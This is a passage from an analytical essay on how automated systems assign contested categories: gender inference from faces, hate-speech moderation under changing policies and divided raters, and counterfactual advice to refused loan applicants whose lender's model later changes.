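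Some researchers conclude that software should not infer gender at all. Under this policy of abstention, an operator doesn't assign the category to anyone, rather than using a model that declines only doubtful cases. Os Keyes made an early and influential argument for it in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), after reviewing 58 papers on automatic gender recognition. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of physiology. A system built on those assumptions cannot correctly classify many transgender people. Keyes did not think that adding their photographs to the training data would solve this, because the software would still classify people regardless of what they say about themselves. The consequences could be serious if such a system controlled entry to toilets or other single-sex spaces.

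Someone who thinks that people can know their own gender better than an observer has good reason to accept this argument. Grover's supporters would reject that premise, but they also have reason to distrust face classifiers. In the invented example, the filter admits 70 people whom they regard as men, 60 of them transgender women, and rejects 194 people whom they regard as women. People who disagree about who is a woman can therefore agree that a photograph is a poor way to determine it.

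In 2020 Google's image-labelling service stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman", and in 2022 Microsoft said it would retire software that inferred gender and several other attributes from faces.

Tickle's case is a partial exception to Keyes's account. The software classified her as a woman, as Australian law supports, and a person reversed that decision. If Grover had reviewed every selfie herself instead of using software, Tickle would probably have been excluded in February. Banning automated inference does not stop people from making the same inference by eye.

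### What the EU's ban covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that categorises individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and gender identity are not on the list, so this ban would cover an app that guessed from selfies which women were lesbians, but not one that guessed which applicants were women.

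The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. That exemption could help a developer check whether a collection of faces includes enough people of different races.

It is less clear whether a gender classifier counts as "high-risk", which would bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", and sex is a protected attribute in European discrimination law. But an explanatory passage ties the phrase to the special categories in EU data protection law, which do not include sex. Even if regulators chose the wider reading, the classifier would still be legal. European law therefore lets each operator decide whether to follow most of Keyes's proposal.

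### Services and audits that need the category

Objectors to abstention point out that some organisations need to know who is a woman to do their work. Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs labelled by gender to find that software failed darker-skinned women. An employer needs similar labels to test whether its hiring software favours men. Grover testified that large numbers of men had tried to join Giggle, though Bromwich noted that she might have been counting transgender women among them. Australian law allows some single-sex services and sports rules, but Giggle did not rely on those exemptions.

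These needs are reasons to have the category, but they do not show that software should infer it from a face. An organisation can ask people or look at their documents instead.

Asking applicants is usually best for an audit. They have little reason to lie on a confidential form that does not affect their chances, and they can say that neither "man" nor "woman" fits. Their answers will not always match the legal definition, so a British employer that must report by biological sex would have to ask about that explicitly and explain why. Self-declaration is weaker for entry to a women-only service, because a man who wants to harass women can tick the box. The service can remove him for his behaviour, but only after he has joined.

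Documents are harder to fake, but different documents record sex under different rules. A Scottish birth certificate may list someone as "female" who is a man under the Equality Act, and the marker on an American passport may depend on the year of issue. Checking documents also reveals private history. In September 2026 a tribunal in New South Wales awarded A$35,000 to a transgender health worker whose employer had asked for previous names during a routine check. The worker knew the person asking, who would also sit on the interview panel, and feared that the names would lead to harassment. The blog Law and Religion Australia, which reports the case, considers the decision wrong. An employer could avoid much of the problem by giving such checks to staff who have no part in choosing the candidate.

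Software can classify people from their faces quickly, without paperwork or questions. That makes it attractive to an app with thousands of applicants, but it also means that people may not know they have been classified or have any chance to correct the result. Inference from a face is hard to justify as the basis for excluding anyone. If an app uses it at all, it could respond to a doubtful result by asking for more information, and ask the same of a random sample of other applicants so that women who look masculine are not the only ones who have to explain themselves.

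An app operating in both Australia and Britain would still need a different written admission rule for each country. British law can permit a women-only service to exclude transgender women if it has a sufficient reason, while Giggle's exclusion of Tickle was unlawful in Australia. Lawyers can write those rules and revise them after a judgment or an election. If Australia's Parliament adopted a biological definition, the app could change its question and ask its Australian users again. Running the old selfies through a better classifier would not give it the information it needed.

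## Hate speech rules, rater disagreement and models that read the policy

Social media companies write their own definitions of hate speech and can change them in a day, whereas the US government spent years on testing and public comment before it revised its racial categories. On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct". The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called the announcement hasty in its statement *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. It also said Meta had published nothing to show that it had studied how the changes would affect people's rights.

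### What the rewrite changed

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page contains the current rules and a marked-up copy of the text they replaced. The policy covers direct attacks on people based on a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, disability, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation.

Meta's old rules banned calling any protected group mentally ill. Meta has kept that ban but exempts claims based on gender or sexual orientation, citing "political and religious discourse" on those subjects. A user may now write that gay people are mentally ill, but not that Muslims are. Meta also stopped banning the claim that a protected group doesn't exist, which it had ranked among the most serious violations.

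The old text also banned three comparisons with objects: women as household objects, transgender people as "it", and Black people as farm equipment. Meta removed the first two but moved the third to a list of harmful stereotypes, so it is still banned. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), a report for a project that tracks changes to online terms, says Meta now allows all three, which is wrong about the third. An engineer who relabelled old posts by looking only at the deleted lines would make the same mistake.

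### A classifier trained on the old rules

Suppose a classifier learned from posts that reviewers labelled in 2024, when the rules required them to mark "gay people are mentally ill" as hateful. The classifier still gives the sentence a score of, say, 0.9, so the platform removes it even though the rules now allow it. Raising the cut-off would not solve this, because "Muslims are mentally ill" probably has a similar score and still breaks the rules. The classifier needs to learn an exception for two characteristics, but its training data contain no examples of one.

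If a database labels posts only as "hate speech" and doesn't record which rule each one broke, someone has to review them all again when a rule is dropped. Even if it does record the rule, developers can't reverse every label under it. A post that calls gay people mentally ill and includes a slur still violates the ban on slurs.

A platform can update its classifier more easily after loosening a rule than after tightening one. If reviewers check the posts that the classifier flags, they will clear those that the new rules allow, and each decision gives the developers a corrected label. But if Meta restored the old ban two years later, the retrained classifier would no longer flag these posts. Reviewers would see only the ones that users reported, so the developers would have to search for more examples.

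### How a majority vote makes a label

People can disagree about hateful posts even when they have plenty of time and the same rules. In April 2025 the Oversight Board published its first 11 decisions since the rewrite. Its members split on six of the posts, including two videos about transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports, which a majority voted to leave up.

Training labels usually come from people who spend much less time on each case. A developer pays several raters to judge each comment and stores the majority's answer. In one widely used dataset, 17,280 raters judged 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, a loose term for abusive or unwelcome content. Five people rated each comment from 0 to 4. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

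A majority vote works if dissenting raters have made random mistakes, but it fails if one group consistently sees something that others miss. Suppose 30% of a pool of raters recognise a certain phrase as an insult to people like them, and the other 70% think it is harmless. A developer assigns five random raters to each of 1,000 comments that contain the phrase. At least three of the five will come from the smaller group about 16% of the time, so the majority vote will label about 160 comments "hateful". The developer will probably assume those labels are noise. A classifier trained on this data will give all such comments a score of about 0.16, and the platform will leave them all up.

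In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in the toxicity dataset. They trained a standard classifier to give each comment a single score and compared that score with individual raters' answers. On the five-point scale, its scores differed from White raters' answers by 0.87 points on average and from Black raters' answers by 1.12. About four in five raters in the test were White.

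### Carelessness or settled opinion

Some disagreement among raters surely comes from carelessness. Raters work fast for little money, and some click without reading. If carelessness explained most of the disagreement, a majority vote would be a sensible way to clean the data.

An earlier study tested this by using comments that the same person had rated twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, reasoned that a rater who gives two different answers must have departed at least once from the answer he or she would usually give. Let p be the chance of such a slip. With two possible answers, raters contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

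r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

They applied this method to 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The data included 100,696 repeat ratings. Where 55 to 60% of raters had chosen "toxic", raters contradicted their own ratings 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.176. For a comment that six raters called toxic and four did not, the method estimates that 54% of answers are settled judgements of "toxic", 28% are settled judgements of "not toxic" and 18% are slips. Excluding the slips, about a third of the settled judgements are "not toxic", contrary to the majority label.

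Disagreement among raters limits how well any classifier can do. Models for the Jigsaw task had reached an AUC of 0.95 when developers compared them with majority labels. Gordon and colleagues calculated that an imaginary model that always matches the majority would have an AUC of only 0.73 when judged against each rater's settled opinion. A real model fell from 0.97 to 0.73 under the same test. Retraining would not remove the gap, because a classifier that gives one answer per comment must disagree with some raters when they are split. By contrast, when raters had to decide which meaning of a word a sentence used, the imaginary model matched 99.7% of settled answers.

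The objection about carelessness holds for some datasets more than others. When people rated web pages for adult content, removing the slips raised the imaginary model's accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all the disagreement was stable. When they rated news articles for credibility, it rose from 49.1% to 62.6%, which suggests that raters were often inconsistent. The second estimate is less certain because no one had rated the same article twice, so the researchers had to infer the slips from patterns across raters.

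A slip need not be careless, either. Someone may hesitate over a borderline comment and notice different parts of it on different days, as one would expect if the boundary is vague. The method groups these hesitations with mistakes. It also seems to remove too few slips. When checked on people who had rated the same comment at least three times, it moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure based on their most frequent answers. The true ceiling for the Jigsaw task may therefore be somewhat above 0.73.

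### Choosing whose judgement counts

When no single answer can satisfy everyone, someone has to choose whose judgment a classifier will follow, and jury learning makes that choice explicit. The developer needs a dataset that records each rater's characteristics, such as gender, race and politics. A model learns from it to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The operator then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. The software draws 100 random juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each one, and uses the result of the median jury. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

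The predictions missed individual raters' answers by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. A version given only each rater's group memberships missed by 0.81. So group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from learning about individual raters, who may disagree more with members of their own group than with people outside it.

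Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from online communities such as Reddit and Discord to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the results. Non-White raters had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original data. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The comments whose label changed were more divisive, with pairs of raters disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

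Using a jury only moves the dispute from whether a comment is hateful to who sits on the jury. The study acknowledges that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid both taking a position and accepting blame. But a majority vote also depends on who votes, and in this dataset 74% of the raters were White because of who happened to sign up for the work. Nobody chose that composition, and few users could have found out about it, whereas outsiders can at least argue about who should fill a jury's 12 named seats.

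They can join it only if the operator publishes the seats, as Gordon and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a jury makes it easier to change the rules quietly. Anyone can check the marked-up text of Meta's rewrite, but an operator could reverse thousands of decisions by replacing three jurors, without changing the policy. The software can calculate the smallest change of seats that would reverse a given result. This helps an auditor see how fragile a decision is, but it would also help an operator who wanted a particular outcome. A record of every jury composition the operator tried would make it harder to hide that the jury was chosen for its result.

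A jury also cannot reflect changes in opinion without new data. Its jurors are predictions based on people's past answers, and a word that seemed harmless to those people then may have become an insult since. The operator would have to collect new answers from the same raters or recruit new ones.

Researchers have since used raters' backgrounds to calculate the label. A Bayesian method from 2025 estimates one label for each item and identifies where raters of a particular background systematically disagree with it. The method would reveal the dissenting 30% in the earlier example, but someone would still have to decide whether their view should prevail.

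### Giving the model the written rule

Majority votes and juries both rely on stored judgements. Another approach is to give a model the policy itself each time it classifies something. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose, and anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they interpret whatever policy the developer supplies at the time of use.

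The operator writes the policy in ordinary language, including definitions and exceptions, and sends it to the model with a post. The model reasons through the policy in writing and returns a label. To change the rule, the operator edits the text. Nobody has to relabel old posts or train a new model first, so a new rule can take effect in hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

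This would have made Meta's change much easier. An engineer could have added the exception for gender and sexual orientation, had the model label the same 10,000 posts under the old and new texts, and sent reviewers only the posts whose label changed. If Meta later restored the ban, it could apply the restored text to its archive to find posts that had become violations, without waiting for user reports.

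In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), models had to apply several policies to each text at once and were marked correct only if they got every label right. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5, a much bigger general model, got 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal tool for the same job got 52.2%.

A model could score 46.3% and still apply each policy correctly well over half the time. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that got each one right 86% of the time would get all five right on 47% of texts. The report does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. On two public collections of labelled text, the new models did about as well as GPT-5 and the internal tool.

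OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. Reading a policy for every post also takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI's internal tool uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the larger model reviews. If those classifiers learned an older rule, they may never pass on the posts that a new rule forbids. A platform that changes its policy therefore has to check the smaller classifiers too, for example by sending a random sample of unflagged posts to the larger model.

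### What models count as hateful without a definition

OpenAI's published tests compare the model's answers with one fixed set of labels. They do not check whether its answers change under two conflicting definitions of the same category. A model might therefore score well because its default judgments already match OpenAI's definition of hate speech, and it could do worse with a policy that defines hate speech differently.

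Models have default standards for what counts as hateful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including four general language models and several dedicated moderation tools. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with the same set of hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to find out what each one classifies as hateful by default.

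Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Google's Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's moderation tool. The systems disagree somewhat less than these averages suggest, because companies use different scales, and a 0.5 from one system may mean the same as a 0.7 from another. Comparing groups within a single system avoids this problem.

| Target of the same hateful sentences | OpenAI's moderation tool | Mistral's moderation tool |
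|---|---|---|
| "Christians" | 0.814 | 0.970 |
| "Woke people" | 0.417 | 0.943 |

OpenAI's moderation tool scored attacks on Christians about twice as high as identical attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's scored them almost the same. Either pattern could be correct, depending on how a platform defines hate speech. Meta's policy treats religion as a protected characteristic but not political opinion, so a platform with similar rules would want the gap, while one that forbids abuse of any group would not. A company that picks a moderation tool without checking how it scores attacks on different groups is adopting someone else's definition of hate speech.

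The systems also differed on sentences that pair a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated them as harmful, while others gave more weight to the positive sentiment, according to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work. Neither approach exactly fits Meta's policy, which allows people to use slurs about themselves in an empowering way if the intention is clear.

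All seven systems date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may give different scores. An operator that upgrades its model and has not supplied a definition of hate speech may therefore change its working definition without deciding to.

### When the supplied definition conflicts with the learned one

Supplying a definition helps only if the model follows it. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) gave language models three definitions of hate speech, and their answers changed with the definition. The models marked more personal attacks as hate speech under a definition from Wikipedia than under the other two, which covered only attacks on groups. But they kept their own biases under all three, and the study concludes that they relied more on what they had already learned than on the definition alone.

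*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes a larger experiment that measured how far instructions can correct a model. It tested nine general-purpose models on collections of comments from social media, news sites, forums and online games. Each collection had its own definition of what counted. One included only attacks on people's identity, while another included any disruptive behaviour in a game. The models first classified comments given only the category's name, then again with the correct definition, labelled examples, or both.

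The added instructions corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. Errors made with high confidence were especially persistent. Instructions can also make correct answers wrong. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 comments wrong without the instructions. At the measured rate, the instructions would fix about 70 of them. If they also turned 5% of the 800 correct answers into errors, that would add 40 errors, leaving a net improvement of only about 30 comments.

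Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to classify more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections). Memorising the comments gave no such advantage. This suggests that, as a simple first check before choosing a model, an operator could ask several for their definitions and compare them with its own.

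The 34.8% may understate how well models follow a definition. An "error" here is a disagreement with the stored label, and raters do not always apply the written definition. In some of the uncorrected answers, the model may have applied the definition correctly when the raters did not. Newer models may also well do better than these nine, which were released between 2023 and early 2025. Unlike OpenAI's safeguard models, none of the nine was built specifically to apply a supplied policy.

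The experiment also shows that models respond to definitions, even wrong ones. When the researchers gave them a definition from a different collection, such as one for hate speech when the task was to find any disruptive behaviour, the labels shifted systematically but the models' stated confidence did not fall. So if an engineer accidentally leaves last year's policy in place, the model will apply it as confidently as the current one. The operator also cannot rely on the model's explanation. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of its safeguard models can include language that does not reflect the policy they were given.

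Meta's rewrite added several exceptions, and exceptions may need particular care. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that models usually gave the same answer when asked three times, but that exceptions in a definition generally made them less consistent.

An operator can test for all this by changing one clause of the policy and checking which labels change. For example, a platform could collect 100 posts that call gay people mentally ill and 100 that make the same claim about Muslims. The model should flag all 200 under Meta's old text and only the 100 about Muslims under the new text. If it still flags 40 of the posts about gay people under the new text, the meaning it learned in training is overriding the written exception. If it stops flagging some of the posts about Muslims, it is applying the exception too broadly. The test needs only a few hundred posts,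 and the operator can rerun it whenever the policy or the model changes.

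## Advice to refused applicants when the model later changes

When an organisation adopts a new definition, some people may still be acting on the old one. For a lender that decides by score, each retraining of its model can change who counts as creditworthy. A bank may tell a refused applicant what she would have to change to get a loan, and she may spend a year doing so. If the bank retrains its model in the meantime, her efforts may no longer be enough.

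### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain automated decisions by describing a small change that would have reversed them. For example, a lender might say that it refused an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved her at £45,000. Software finds such a change by searching for the features closest to hers that produce a different result. The lender does not have to reveal how its model works. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

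The closest features may be ones the applicant cannot reach, such as a younger age. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to changes a person can make. They defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model. Finding the best advice is then an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(δ) subject to f(x + δ) = approve, with δ in A(x)

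Here x is the applicant's features, δ is the changes she makes, f is the lender's model and A(x) is the set of changes she could make. For example, she can close two of her five credit cards but not half of one, and she can earn a doctorate but not lose it. If no change in A(x) leads to approval, the software can prove that she has no recourse under this model.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 3 points per £5,000 of annual income and 2 points per £1,000 of savings, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. Ines earns £30,000 and has saved £4,000, so she scores 26. She could gain the four points she needs by earning about £6,667 more a year or by saving another £2,000. If a £5,000 pay rise would take her as much effort as saving £3,000, the first option would take twice as much effort as the second. The lender therefore advises her to save another £2,000.

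Ines can put aside £250 a month, so this takes her eight months. After six months the lender refits its model to newer data. The score is now 3a + b and the cut-off is 27. When Ines reapplies with a = 6 and b = 6, she scores 24, and the lender refuses her again. She followed the advice exactly, and it was correct when the lender gave it.

### How often advice fails in simulations

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same, because the applicant's other circumstances change while she is following it. To study this, De Toni, Teso and colleagues added artificial trends, such as incomes that move with the job market, to three public datasets, two about income or loans and one about reoffending (*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, 2024). They then simulated 2,000 people over 100 time steps, kept the classifier fixed, and checked whether changes made at later steps still led to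 approval.

On the loan data, advice from the methods that ignored time worked in 78% to 92% of cases at step 50, but in only 7% to 39% at step 100. These methods included a safety margin, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually exceed it. Giving the applicant new advice when she returns doesn't solve the problem either, because that advice also takes time to follow.

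Their remedy is to forecast how the applicant's circumstances will have changed by the time she acts, and to find the easiest change that works across those forecasts. On the loan data, this kept 72% of advice valid at step 100, but the result varied widely across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. On the reoffending data, the forecasts underestimated the trend, and only 78% of the remedy's advice was still valid at the end, compared with 87% for an ordinary method. On the income data, one ordinary method declined only from 98% to 97%. A lender would therefore need good forecasts before it could rely on the remedy.

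Ines's problem is closer to the one Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) study in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, where the model itself keeps changing. They used three artificial data streams in which the correct boundary between two classes gradually moves. They trained a model on 1,000 cases, generated advice designed to keep working when the model changes, and then updated the model on another 2,000 cases. On the stream with the strongest effect, only 29% of the original advice still worked at the end with one type of model and 35% with another. On the second stream, 75% and 71% still worked, and on the third, almost all of it did.

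Kostrzewa and colleagues propose repairing the advice as the model changes. Their software checks each piece of advice after every ten new cases. If the advice has stopped working or is close to failing, the software moves the target a small step towards recent cases in the desired class, while pulling it back towards the person's original features. This kept 95% to 100% of advice valid.

That figure counts the repaired advice, not the advice applicants first received, so it is less reassuring for them than it looks. In Ines's case, the lender would write to her after six months and tell her to save £5,000 instead of £2,000. The advice would be valid again, but she would have to save the extra £3,000. Repair does let her learn of the change before she reapplies, and the software can also tell her if the new model would approve her original application.

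Neither study shows how often real lenders' advice fails. De Toni and colleagues point out that banks hold records of people who reapply but rarely share them, and Kostrzewa and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. A bank could measure the failure rate by keeping each piece of advice it gives and testing it against every later model.

### Advice that changes the next model

The lender's advice may be why savings count for less in the new model. Suppose many refused applicants borrowed £2,000 from relatives, showed the lender a larger balance and then returned the money. Savings would predict repayment less well, and a model refitted to these cases would give savings less weight. Applicants who had saved the money themselves would lose points too.

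König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They distinguish changes that make a person better qualified from changes that only alter the signs of being qualified. A job applicant who earns a master's degree in software engineering will probably know more about programming. One who uses a tool to post automatic daily updates to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, only looks more active. If enough applicants use such tools, later models will give no weight to GitHub activity.

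In a simulation by König and colleagues based on college admissions data, standard methods produced advice to change the signs of being qualified rather than to become better qualified. The acceptance rate of people who followed this advice fell by nearly 80% once the model was refitted. The size of the fall partly reflects the researchers' choice to make those changes easier than real improvement. Advice limited to real improvement stayed valid in every simulation they ran, and they recommend that organisations give only this kind of advice.

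This is a good rule for lenders, but it requires them to know what causes people to repay. Even good advice can fail in special cases. König and colleagues construct an example in which people who earn a degree on a model's recommendation work less independently than those who already had one. When the model is refitted, it gives the degree less weight and rejects everyone who has one.

Lenders also have reason to use features that applicants cannot manipulate, such as age or the length of their credit history. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change and does not give everyone the same answer. Such a model might be easier to game. Using features that people can change only by becoming better able to repay, such as the size of their debts, would reduce this conflict.

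### Who pays to keep advice valid

The table shows several ways a lender can deal with the risk that its model will change before Ines finishes saving.

| Approach | What the lender tells Ines | If the model stays the same | If the lender refits it after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | Save £2,000 | Approval after 8 months | Refusal after 8 months |
| Robust advice | Save £5,000 | Approval, with £3,000 more saved than she needed | Approval after 20 months |
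| Expiry date | Save £2,000; this holds for six months | Approval after 8 months, if she carries on past the date | Refusal, but with warning |
| Promise to honour advice | Save £2,000 within a year | Approval after 8 months | Approval after 8 months, at the lender's risk |

Robust advice is to make a change large enough to qualify under a range of possible future models. To qualify under both the old and the new model in the example, Ines would need 5 units of effort instead of 2. All of that effort falls on her, even if the model never changes. If she takes 20 months, the lender may have refitted the model a second time by then.

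This burden is unlikely to fall equally on everyone. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested three methods of robust advice in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. Advice that survived more model changes generally came with larger gaps between demographic groups in how much people had to change. They attribute this to robust advice steering people towards regions of the data where approved cases clearly outnumber refused ones, which tend to reflect how the majority behaves. For example, a self-employed applicant might be able to qualify by showing two more years of accounts, but the safest advice could be to take a salaried job. In some tests, the gaps kept growing after the advice had become as reliable as it could get.

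A lender that already knows when it will next refit its model can easily add an expiry date to its advice. Ines could then have worked out at the start that saving £250 a month was too slow. Someone who can save £500 a month would finish in four months and get the loan. The date therefore protects applicants with spare income, but only tells the others that they won't reach the target in time.

Wachter and colleagues suggested the fourth approach in 2017. A lender could keep using the old model for people it had already advised, or agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Suppose 120 people a year complete the old advice but fail the new model, their default rate is four percentage points higher than other borrowers', and each default costs £3,000. Honouring the old advice would cost the lender about £14,400 a year, or £1.44 per borrower if spread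 over 10,000 borrowers. If the lender didn't honour it, each of the 120 people could lose months of effort.

A lender might object that honouring old advice means treating Ines differently from a new applicant with the same income and savings. This objection is weak, because Ines did what the lender asked. The lender might also object that the new model is better, so honouring old advice means making loans the lender now considers too risky. This objection is stronger if the new model predicts that people like Ines will probably default, since a loan she cannot repay would hurt her as well. The promise could exclude applicants whose predicted risk has risen above a published limit, but the lender should have to show this for each applicant it refuses.

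Ganesh and colleagues offer a cheaper way for lenders to share the burden. Developers who retrain a model often produce several versions that are about equally accurate, and they could choose the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If a randomly chosen version would approve Ines with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independently chosen versions would approve her is

1 − (1 − p)^k

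With five versions, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.97, while a probability of 0.05 rises only to 0.23, so the method helps borderline applicants most. The formula covers one person at a time, but a lender uses one model for everybody, and the version that keeps Ines's advice valid may invalidate someone else's. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten or a hundred versions increased the share of valid advice but did not always bring it to 100%. Developers could also train models to keep past advice valid, and *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* cites a proposal to penalise updates that would invalidate it.

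Choosing a model this way protects Ines only at the lender that does it. Robust advice is more likely to help her at other banks too, which matters if she plans to apply to several. For an applicant who applies to only one lender, a promise with a deadline seems the fairest of these approaches, because the lender decides when to change the model and can spread the cost.

### Changing oneself or challenging the decision

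All this advice assumes that the lender was right to refuse Ines and that she should change. Contestation lets her argue that the lender should change its decision instead.

She may dispute the facts. If the lender overlooked £10,000 of freelance income, her correct value for a is 8 and her score under the original model is 32, so she should have received the loan at once. If she had followed the advice, she would have spent eight months saving to make up for the lender's mistake.

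A refused applicant may accept the facts but dispute the category. The lender may have classed her freelance work as "irregular income" and left it out of her total, although the same three clients have paid her every month for ten years. Someone at the lender has to decide what the category is for, because no further document would settle whether her income is irregular. That decision will also affect other freelancers.

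Or she may object to the rule itself. She could argue that savings partly reflect whether an applicant's parents are rich, and that a lender should look at whether she has paid her rent on time. One complaint will rarely change a lending model, but many could show the lender or a regulator where it needs revision.

Contesting a refusal takes time and confidence, and an applicant who was correctly refused under a reasonable rule will gain nothing from it. Advice on what to change is more useful to her. Such advice can also help an applicant contest a refusal. If Ines learns that income was the deciding factor, she knows which entry to check. Without that explanation, as Wachter and colleagues note, a person might have to look through tens of thousands of records for an error.

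An explanation that an applicant cannot act on can still be valuable evidence of how a model made its prediction. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model on law school data known to produce bias against Black students. When they asked what would raise one Black student's predicted grade to the average, the answer included a higher entrance exam score and being white. The student cannot become white, but the answer shows that race affected the prediction. An explanation that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race had no effect, since it describes only some of the factors behind a decision.

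Software that searches only for changes a person can make would have recommended that the student get a higher exam score, and the influence of race would have stayed hidden. An organisation should therefore run one search limited to those changes, to advise people, and another without that limit, to check whether a protected characteristic affected the result.

### What the law provides

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These rights do not apply if an employee genuinely makes the decision with the software's help.

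A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court overtook the 2017 argument by Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. In the case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She had no obvious need to improve her finances, and wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

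The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must give her an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted by the German site datenschutz-notizen). The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court must see the information and weigh her interests against the company's, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

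Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, and the right applies even if the decision was not fully automated. Systems that assess individuals' credit count as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

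It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the postponed rules, which are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, most of which took effect in August 2026. On a literal reading, a refused applicant can already use Article 86. A lender could reply that the provision classifying systems as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so no system has that status yet. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

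American law gives a narrower right that applies more widely. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice giving the main reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Congress put this duty in the statute itself, so a regulator cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance. But if the notice cites "insufficient savings", Ines still doesn't know how much more she needs, and if it cites a short credit history, she can only wait. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of changes that would lead to approval. If the problem is an error in her credit report, she can dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

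These laws concern decisions a lender has already made, and none of them requires it to honour its advice after changing its model. To hold the lender to that advice, Ines needs a contractual promise or some other legal basis, such as a claim that the advice misled her.

### Where recourse has little to offer

Some decisions depend on things that a person cannot change. OXREC, the Dutch reoffending tool, forecasts a lower risk of violent reoffending for women, so its formula implies that a man could reduce his score by becoming a woman. Software that excludes such changes would search for others, such as a higher income or a different neighbourhood, and would report that he had no recourse if those were not enough. That result does not help him, but an auditor can use such results to count how many people a model refuses whatever they do.

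Other changes are possible but unreasonable to ask for. A person can change her name, leave her religion or end a marriage, but Ustun and colleagues say that developers should not treat marital status as something applicants can be asked to change. Giggle, the women-only app, could have advised Roxanne Tickle to submit a selfie in which she looked more feminine. She might have been able to, but the advice would have relied on the standard she was challenging. When people dispute whether a category should depend on a trait at all, a developer who advises applicants on how to alter the trait takes one side.

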